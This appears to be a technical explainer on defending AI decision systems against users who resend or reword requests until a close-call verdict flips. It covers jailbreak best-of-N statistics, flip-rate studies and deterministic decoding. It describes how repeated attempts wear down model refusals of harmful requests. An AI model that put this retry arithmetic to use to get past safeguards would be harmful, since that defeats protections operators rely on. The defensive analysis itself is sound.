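# Defenses against resampling and rephrasing attacks on close calls by AI systems

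## Close calls and the arithmetic of trying again

AI systems now decide many small matters on request, such as whether to grant a refund, release a document or answer a risky question. When a system's reasons for two options are nearly balanced, the decision is a close call, and it can change if someone repeats or rephrases the request. A person who wants a particular outcome can keep asking until they get it, because each refusal takes only a minute or so and an approval is final.

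Either verdict in a close call may be defensible on its own, but allowing repeated attempts favors people who keep asking. A system that approves 40% of these requests on the first attempt will approve nearly all of them for people who persist, but still only 40% for people who accept a refusal. Operators can respond by removing randomness from the decision, polling the system on several wordings, rewriting requests into a standard form, keeping the earlier verdict when a request is repeated, or monitoring for similar requests. How much these defenses help depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed and whether attempts are independent.

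### From request to verdict

A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), one after another. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The drawn token joins the text, and the model repeats the step. Temperature is a setting that scales the logits before the draw. At temperature T, a token i with logit z_i has the probability

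P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature (T) below 1 widens the probability gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a T above 1 narrows them. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0, though in practice verdicts can still vary a little at this setting.

Suppose the verdict depends on a single token, "approve" or "deny", and the odds of approval at a temperature of 1 are two to three, a 40% chance. Halving the temperature squares the odds, making them four to nine, so the system still approves in 31% of runs. The same change cuts a 2% chance of approval to 0.04%. Moderately lowering the temperature therefore nearly eliminates stray approvals when the system strongly favors denial, but the outcome of a close call still depends heavily on chance.

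Real systems usually write some reasoning before they decide, and an early sampled choice, such as which consideration comes up first, can influence everything after it. The approval chance, p, is therefore the share of complete runs on one fixed text that end in the attacker's preferred verdict. An operator can't read p from a single logit and has to estimate it by running the text many times. The simple odds rule also holds only roughly. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on attempts to get small open models to answer harmful requests. The rule overstated the effect of temperature, and a version in which part of the model's resistance did not depend on temperature reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

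The margin is the distance of p from one half. A request with p = 0.4 has a margin of 0.1, and one with p = 0.02 has a margin of 0.48. Verdicts should waver more when margins are small, and there is some evidence that small margins occur where one would expect. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The flip rate, meaning the share of cases whose verdict changes across runs or wordings, was 18 to 28% depending on the model. Requests that a model complied with more often also got less stable verdicts, but that correlation is partly built in, since a request that a model always refuses is stable by definition. The breakdown by topic is more informative. Verdicts were most stable on self-harm and least stable on copyright, where it is much harder to say what counts as harm.

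### Resending, rewording and adding facts

Resampling means sending the identical request again. Because the text is the same, the sender gets another random draw with the same p. Rephrasing means sending the same request in different words, with no new relevant facts. The model then computes its scores from different tokens, so p rises or falls before the draw.

A customer who comes back with an employer's letter confirming a dismissal is adding information, not resampling or rephrasing. The letter is relevant, and a system that ignored it would make worse decisions, so any defense has to allow for new information. It can be hard to tell new information from rephrasing. Moving the hardship to the first sentence adds nothing, but mentioning for the first time that the lost job also ended the customer's health insurance does add something, if it is true. Inventing facts is fraud, and the remedy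 is to verify what customers claim.

### A refund request in two versions

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A customer-service agent built on a language model must weigh a customer's hardship against the rules when deciding whether to grant a refund requested after the deadline.

- **Close case.** The agent approves the original text in 40% of runs. For rewordings the approval chance ranges from 25% to 60% and averages 40%, and one rewording in four lies above 50%.
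- **Clear case.** The agent approves the original text in 2% of runs, and no rewording gets above 10%.

The attacker is a customer who sees only the system's verdicts, not probabilities or scores. The customer can resend and reword a request as often as they like and may hold several accounts, but doesn't make up facts and stops at the first approval.

Laboratories often assume a stronger attacker. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes tests in which the attacker optimizes directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers typically do not know the deployment they are targeting and repeated attempts raise their chance of detection. But the refund customer has the deployment open in a browser window, and repeated attempts are only risky if somebody is looking for them.

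### Counting attempts

If one attempt succeeds with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker's query budget is the number of attempts needed to succeed, either on average or with a stated probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. The mean number of attempts, m, therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. To succeed with probability at least s, the attacker needs k attempts, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p).

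For the refund, resending the original text works out as follows.

| Attempts | Close case (p = 40%) | Clear case (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 6 | 95% | 11% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 149 | over 99.9% | 95% |

An attacker needs 2.5 attempts on average to succeed in the close case and 50 in the clear one. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs 6 attempts in the close case and 149 in the clear one. Sending six messages requires no software or skill. Sending 149 by hand is tedious, but a script can do it easily.

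Rewording at random helps this attacker little. If every attempt uses a new random wording, each succeeds with the average chance of 40%, and the budget is again 2.5. Sending one random wording twice is slightly worse than sending two different ones, because a poor choice hurts both attempts. If p lies between 25% and 60%, both attempts fail at most 39% of the time with one repeated wording, against 36% with two separate wordings. Biroli treats the number of wordings and the number of draws per wording as separate budgets. In that model, the two count about equally while there are few draws per wording, but further draws on the same wording then add less and less.

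Rewording gives an attacker a chance to find a good text and reuse it. With a wording that has a 60% chance of approval, the mean falls to 1.7 attempts, and 4 attempts give better than a 95% chance of success. But the attacker sees only verdicts and stops searching at the first approval, so knowing a good wording mostly helps with a later refund request or when the attacker shares it with others. If an operator makes the agent always return its more probable verdict, only wordings with more than a 50% chance of approval will be approved, and they will be approved every time.

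The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A defense can lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or it can make the second attempt depend on the first, in which case the formula no longer applies.

### When p differs from request to request

An operator faces a whole caseload, and the single-request formula misleads badly when someone applies it to an average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, the hiding of malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every case had p = 4.7%, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. Anthropic reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks, with extended thinking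 and without additional safeguards. There 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and a uniform p of that size would break about 27 of 40 scenarios within the 200 attempts allowed for each. The attacker broke 13. Some scenarios were much easier than the average and many were much harder. (The attempts in these tests were not simple resends, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into the mathematics. They study jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce what its training taught it to refuse, and assume that each request has its own fixed p drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

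p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

and mean α/(α + β). A small α piles requests up near p = 0. Given its p, a request survives N independent attempts with chance (1 − p)^N. Averaging that over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, exactly:

S(N) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls at roughly the same rate.

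After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the survivors are roughly the requests with p under 1/N. Near zero the Beta density behaves like p^(α−1), and the area under that curve from 0 to 1/N, which approximates the surviving fraction, is proportional to (1/N)^α. For any single request, the chance of surviving N attempts still falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 159 jailbreak requests and proved that the slower power law for the whole set appears only when enough requests have p close to 0. Llama 3 8B had no such concentration of requests near p = 0. Every request broke within the available attempts, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law would allow.

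One of the fits by Feng and colleagues, for a simple attack on GPT-4.1-mini, shows how large the effect is. With α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, the average attempt succeeds about 15% of the time. If every request had that same chance of being broken, a fifth would survive ten attempts and almost none would survive a hundred. Under the Beta law, about 50% remain unbroken after ten attempts, 23% after a hundred and 10% after a thousand, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unbroken share by a factor of only 2.3. The measured share at a thousand attempts was 7%. A second attack on the same model had a higher success rate on one attempt but lost its lead by the fifteenth because its α was smaller. Ranking attacks or defenses by single-attempt success rates can therefore give the wrong order for repeated attempts.

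The law also predicts well from little data. With 100 attempts per request, an estimate based on the fitted α missed the success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Inserting each request's observed frequency into 1 − (1 − p)^N missed by 12.04 points, largely because this method treats a request with no success in the first 100 attempts as unbreakable. Some requests may in fact be unbreakable, for instance when a fixed rule outside the model caps refunds. Feng and colleagues allow for this by setting p = 0 for a share π of requests, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π.

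But the Beta shape is an assumption, and it passed statistical tests in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Biroli disputes the fixed exponent. In his data on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. A log-normal distribution of p, which has fewer requests extremely close to zero, predicted the results at 10,000 attempts better than the Beta did. If he is right, the Beta law overestimates how many requests will still be failing after many attempts, and Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors tend in that direction. Automated judges labeled his successes, and a human audit confirmed only 14% of one judge's flags, but the pattern also held under a stricter judge.

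The dispute matters less than it might seem for close calls. At p = 0.4, only 0.6% of requests are refused ten times in a row, well before the far tail matters, so the requests left in a mixed caseload are nearly all clear cases. An attacker can make the same inference. Six refusals in a row are 19 times as likely in the clear refund case as in the close one, so a customer with several late refunds to try would do better to drop a request that has failed six times and move on to the next.

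## How often verdicts change on a second try

Two large 2026 studies measured how often models change a verdict when nothing relevant in the request has changed. Larsen sent identical harmful requests many times and counted how often models switched between refusing and complying. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) reworded everyday moral dilemmas and counted how often models changed whom they blamed. The models in both studies are older or much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but several more limited tests cover newer systems.

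### The same request with a new random draw

Larsen's 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with no jailbreak text added. Each of the four models, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the sequence of random draws. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

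The study's stability index is the share of a request's 20 answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20

An index of 1 means that all 20 labels agree. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 labels agree. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests changed label at least once, but only 6.7 to 12.0% were unstable. So in most of the requests that changed, no more than four of the 20 labels differed from the most common one.

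The flip rate is higher because one dissenting answer is enough to count as a flip, so it also grows with the number of runs. If a system approves with chance p, the chance that n runs are not unanimous is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For the refund example this gives:

| Runs compared | Close case (p = 40%) | Clear case (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 4% |
| 3 | 72% | 6% |
| 5 | 91% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 33% |

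Over 20 runs, a third of requests as clear as the second refund would get a different verdict at least once. The stability index separates the two cases better, at about 0.6 for the close one and 0.98 for the clear one.

Larsen's rates within a single temperature are lower because they compare only five runs. At temperature 0, between 4.9 and 12.0% of requests changed label, probably in part because of rounding differences in the hardware. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6 to 23.6%. Lowering the temperature raised the average index only from 0.942 to 0.977, and Qwen 3 8B flipped about as often at 0.3 as at 1.

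The subject of the request mattered far more. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and compared topics for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its 112 copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89% of them were unstable. Hacking requests averaged 0.862, and 22% were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Copyright requests therefore made up about 100 of the roughly 125 unstable requests that Larsen found for this model in the whole collection. The model would have looked much more stable if the collection had contained fewer of them.

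Part of the measured instability comes from labeling partial answers separately from refusals and compliance. A model that sometimes refuses and sometimes gives a partial answer counts as flipping, even if it never fully complies. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. The 11.4% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs a complete answer.

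The judge also added noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama, it did so in one of 643 sets. Counting only answers that a second judge labeled the same way lowers the flip rate for these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%, but this filter probably also removes some truly borderline answers.

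### The same story in other words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post at a temperature of 0.4. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or nobody was to blame, or that more information was needed.

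Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote 11 variants of each story. Three made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint by retelling the story in the third person or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon. The other six added persuasion, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all agreed with them. Two reviewers checked 100 variants and found the core conflict intact in every one. The models made 129,156 judgments of the variants. A judgment counted as a flip if it differed from the majority verdict in three runs on the original story.

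To measure how close each dilemma was before any editing, the study ran 200 of them 15 times per model and computed the normalized entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1 / ln K) Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, five in this case, and p_k is the share of runs that ended in verdict k. The result is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if all verdicts are equally common. Entropy thus measures how close a call is when there are more than two options, as the margin does when there are two. A 60–40 split between two of the five verdicts scores 0.42. In the refund example, which has only two verdicts, the close case scores 0.97 and the clear case 0.14. The models' averages ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek, so most dilemmas were not close calls for them.

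Verdicts on high-entropy dilemmas were more likely to flip after an edit. The fitted chance of a flip was 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at 0.4. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between self-consistency and flips, but the results section reports 0.23 to 0.49. The lower range is safer to rely on because its analysis used separate runs to measure entropy and to set the original verdict. Even so, an operator can learn something about which requests are vulnerable to rewording by running them several times unchanged.

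The flip rates for the three kinds of edit were as follows.

| Model | Three unedited runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare two different measures when they conclude that surface edits do little beyond random variation. Their reason is that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits lies within the 4 to 13% of dilemmas on which the models disagreed with themselves. A model disagreed with itself if any of three runs differed, while a verdict flipped if one new run differed from an established majority, which happens less often by chance. If a dilemma has two plausible verdicts and the rarer one has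 probability q, three runs disagree with probability 3q(1 − q). A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability q(1 − q)[1 + 4q(1 − q)], which is between a third and two thirds as large.

For GPT-4.1, chance alone would therefore flip 1.3 to 2.6% of verdicts, while surface edits flipped 7.3%. For DeepSeek, chance alone would flip 4.5 to 8.9%, so the 8.2% that flipped after surface edits may be entirely due to chance. Surface edits probably do change some verdicts in the more consistent models.

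Changing the viewpoint flipped verdicts at a rate well above any such floor. Retelling the dilemma in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of dilemmas, the verdict withstood the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. This is a concern for any defense that rewrites requests into a standard form. But the retold versions also came with a differently worded question and different answer labels. Some of the 24.3% average flip rate may be due to the question, which a customer asking for a refund can't edit.

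The study also tested the effect of instructions directly, on 100 unedited stories. When the experimenters moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where an operator keeps standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% changed. Across a sample of 1,200 texts, agreement between structured ways of asking was 67.6%.

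Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects the verdict more than any change to the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they built this sample to contain equal numbers of the four blame verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often (the paper gives 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another). A sample with more of these contested verdicts will show more flips under any change. The operator writes the instructions, so a customer seeking a refund can exploit this effect only if, for example, the company's chat and email agents use different ones.

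Across the content edits, 58% of flips would have changed a yes-or-no decision about whether the narrator was to blame. The rest only moved between neighboring verdicts, such as from blaming the narrator to blaming both parties. For GPT-4.1, only 28% of flips would have changed the yes-or-no decision. As with Larsen's partial answers, a decision with fewer possible outcomes would look more stable.

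Persuasion often failed to work as intended. A claim that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, but a narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points. In one story, a man asked if he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When an edited version replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models switched to blaming him. A customer who insists on being in the right may therefore lower their chance of approval, but they can try again in a humbler tone.

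### Newer models

There is some evidence that newer models face fewer close calls. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimated how likely each model was to choose a rule-breaking action in each moral scenario. Many of these probabilities were between 25% and 75% for Llama 2 7B, while most were near 0% or 100% for newer and larger models such as GPT-5.1.

In other tests, current models differed widely in how often they repeated their choices. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, gave nine models 285 scenarios in which a person or animal faces little danger and an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy dog stands in five centimeters of water and an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Each model answered every scenario four times at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6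 Sol made the same choice all four times on 92% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 on 88%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 65% and MiniMax M3 on 25%.

The same models were much steadier on easier control questions, such as one where a rubber ball replaced the cat in a scene with a falling cup. Most scored 90 to 100%, although each control had only ten questions. The four human raters chose the object in all 285 original scenarios, so a question can evidently be a close call for a model without being one for people. An operator therefore can't find the close calls just by reading the requests.

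More reasoning made several of these models more consistent. MiniMax M3 went from 25% to 84% consistency when it could decide how long to think, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 65% to 90% at its highest setting. GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to improve and stayed between 87% and 93%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning helped much less when the instructions changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured ways of asking in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without. They also found that models rechecked their reasoning most on the least stable dilemmas, so extra deliberation may indicate a close call as well as partly stabilize the verdict.

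*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares instant and thinking modes in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios. Over three identical runs, the yes-or-no verdict varied on at most 7 scenarios. Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash and on 9% for Qwen3.5. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of a reworded scenario 90 to 100% of the time. Madur takes this as evidence that newer models are much more robust to paraphrase.

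That conclusion rests on only ten pairs of scenarios. A model that changes its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would score ten out of ten about once in 18 tests. Many of the scenarios were also standard examples from moral philosophy, and the models have very likely seen them in training along with the usual answers.

Li and colleagues ran a larger paraphrase check, with 262 rewritten scenarios that two other models had accepted as equivalent to the originals. They tested four of their nine models and found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the person or animal first. But they compared averages, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. A check of this kind would show no effect in the close refund case, where some rewordings do much better than others but on average they do no better than the original text.

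*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which requirements an automated verifier could check, then reworded the question by fixed rules. It compared the answers item by item, separating borderline items from clear ones. Anthropic's Opus contradicted its own answer on 33% of borderline items and 5% of clear ones, and the older GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. Both models were more than six times as likely to contradict themselves on borderline items.

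Identical reruns show the same pattern. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 questions ten times, at temperature 0. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the questions. On the other ten, a pair of runs disagreed 32% of the time, about the rate expected if two of the ten runs dissented. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare answers and found flip rates of 0 to 4% on three knowledge questions, but 18 to 46% on writing and coding questions, where quality is more a matter of taste.

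Models differ even more in how they respond when users argue with a verdict. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often models abandoned an answer after reading a counterargument. The rate differed by up to 80 percentage points between models, while longer arguments changed a given model's rate by at most 10.5 points. GPT-5.1 was among the steadier models. However, a counterargument may contain new reasons, so these rates don't measure the effect of resampling or rephrasing.

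### What an attacker would gain

A flip rate doesn't show the direction of the change. An agent that approves a refund in 98% of runs has the same flip rate as one that approves it in 2%, but an attacker would usually get the refund from the first agent on the first try and would need 50 tries on average with the second. Flip rates also cover a fixed number of runs or edits, while an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

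The results of Li and colleagues are more relevant to attacks because they include the share of scenarios in which at least one of four runs put the person or animal first. This is the success rate for an attacker who wants that verdict and can resend the question three times. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31% of single answers, and four attempts raised the success rate only to 35%. It would have reached 77% if every scenario had carried the same 31% chance. Retrying gained little because Sol's verdict was nearly fixed for most scenarios. For MiniMax M3, four attempts raised the rate from 44% to 85%, close to the 90% expected if every scenario had the same chance. Models with similar success rates on the first attempt can therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to resampling.

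Larsen estimates that an attacker needs a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer. That figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model in which the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. About 55 of those must have complied fully in all 20 runs, since only about 400 varied between full compliance and anything less, so an attacker would not need to retry them. There is no estimate for the other 3,050 combinations, and 20 runs without full compliance don't prove that a request is safe. A request with a 14% chance of success per run would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

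These figures don't cover deliberate searches for the wording or context that works best. *JevOut* (2026) ran such a search on Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, looking for natural-sounding context that would change a correct decision to a specific wrong one. The study resubmitted 100 of the successful contexts ten times each, and 97 produced the same wrong decision at least eight times. Such flips depend little on random sampling, so making the model deterministic would not prevent most of them.

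## Deterministic decoding and fixed random draws

If the same text always gets the same verdict, resending it achieves nothing. An operator can get close to this by using greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, or by reusing the same draw each time the request comes back. Greedy decoding only requires setting the temperature to 0, but on a shared server that doesn't guarantee identical answers. Some of Larsen's verdicts still changed at temperature 0.

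### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

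Every logit results from a long chain of such sums. A server computes logits for many users at once, in a batch, because its graphics processors (GPUs) work much faster that way. A GPU divides the work among many cores, and the best division depends on batch size. With only one request, there is too little work to keep every core busy, so several cores share a single sum and combine their parts, as in (a + b) + (c + d). With many requests, each core takes a whole sum and adds from left to right, as in ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two results differ, so the same request can get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

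Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why a model can answer the same request differently even with deterministic decoding. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers, but a customer controls only one request in the batch, so other people's traffic acts as a random input. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order. However, the operations that run a language model normally don't add numbers in order of arrival, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

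Small differences in the logits change the text only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If rounding moves no logit by more than ε, the top token can change only when its lead is at most 2ε, because the leader can drop by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. After one token changes, the model's input differs at every later step, and the two answers usually diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3 235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

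### Near-ties and close calls

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They ran five open models at temperature 0 and compared the tokens with those from a deterministic reference run, stopping at the first difference. Between 0.3 and 1.3% of steps gave a different token. In four of the models, the reference token was always among the top three candidates in the batched run. At the steps that differed, an average of 2.3 to 3 tokens, including the top one, scored within one logit of the top, compared with fewer than 1.3 at stable steps.

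These rates are small, but they add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token answer would contain at least one change 63% of the time. Most changes are harmless, as with Feynman's birthplace. A change is more dangerous when it occurs in the verdict itself or in an early step that determines which considerations the agent discusses.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities, rather than text, between runs. The probabilities varied considerably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The softmax formula explains at least part of this pattern. If rounding shifts the gap between the "approve" and "deny" logits by a small amount δ, the approval probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. Since p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the close refund and 0.02 for the clear one, the same rounding error changes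 the close refund's approval probability 12 times as much.

Some close calls still have a wide enough margin that rounding would rarely change the verdict. If the verdict is a single token, a 40% approval chance means that "deny" leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 logits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common on these servers, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. For logits of that size, the lead is about three times the gap between values, so rounding in the last step would rarely reverse it. At 49%, the lead is only 0.04, less than one gap, and the verdict could easily depend on the server's traffic. An agent that reasons before giving its verdict is more exposed, because a near-tie anywhere in its reasoning can lead it to a different conclusion.

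### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making the computation batch-invariant, so that a request's numerical results do not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Its engineers rewrote the kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU) for the three operations that add up many terms, which are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Each new kernel adds in the same order for every batch size. Attention was the hardest because its sums get longer as the text grows, and the software has to split them to stay fast. The standard method splits a sum into equal pieces and chooses the number of pieces based on the current workload. The new method fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 terms always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

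Deterministic decoding is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest way to divide the work. A server that normally generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds needed 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than normal, with a better attention kernel.

Serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. With two of the three available attention kernels, the mode slowed inference by 34% on average and by 24 to 46% on individual workloads. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

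The slowdown can also affect people who have no use for determinism. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 ordinary requests together on SGLang and generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, leaves every request on the fast kernels and checks only the ones that need it:

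1. The server generates several dozen candidate tokens in the usual way.
2. It runs these tokens through the same model again in a single pass of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same size, so this second result is repeatable.
3. The server releases the candidates up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there.

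LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second when one request out of 11 was deterministic. In a test with 12 requests arriving per second, the median response took 2.15 seconds without determinism, 2.21 seconds with LLM-42 when 2% of the requests were deterministic, and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode. A company could therefore make only the refund decisions in its chat traffic deterministic, with little slowdown.

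Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further by repeating only the steps at which the top two logits are close. Their system, MarginGate, checked 15 to 19% of steps on two models and added about half as much delay as checking every token. On a model trained to write out long reasoning, it had to check 49.5% of steps. It made every output repeatable in these tests, but the cutoff for a "close" gap comes from trials on sample texts, so repeatability isn't guaranteed for texts that an attacker selects.

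*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the batch size constant. It processes each new prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256. On three large models, it processed 15 to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. Outputs were identical for all 32 test prompts on each model, though the test covered at most eight tokens per prompt. The method suits servers that are always busy. With a single active request and more than 64 slots to fill, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

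The two teams disagree about how well LLM-42 works when every request must be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads, and it had to recompute at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. In their tests it rejected 18% of candidate tokens on Qwen3 8B and 45% on a larger model that sends each token through only some of its parts, perhaps because rounding can change which parts the model uses. Differences in the models and load they tested may explain the disagreement. Both teams find that LLM-42 does well when few requests need determinism, as would be true for a refund agent that mostly answers ordinary questions.

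### Do the production modes deliver?

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used serving program, in two configurations each. It compared complete sets of logits bit for bit while varying the batch, how the server split a long prompt, whether the server was reading a text or generating it, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of comparison.

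| What varied (Gemma 3 4B) | Pairs compared | Matches, production deterministic modes | Matches, Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 296 | 193 to 256 | 296 |
| Cutting up the prompt | 90 | 0 to 70 | 90 |
| Reading or generating | 384 | 3 to 192 | 384 |
| Reusing stored work | 14 | 9 to 13 | 14 |

The last row is the most relevant to resampling. When a customer resends a message, the server may reuse intermediate results from the first attempt. The second attempt can then take a different numerical path even if nobody else is using the server.

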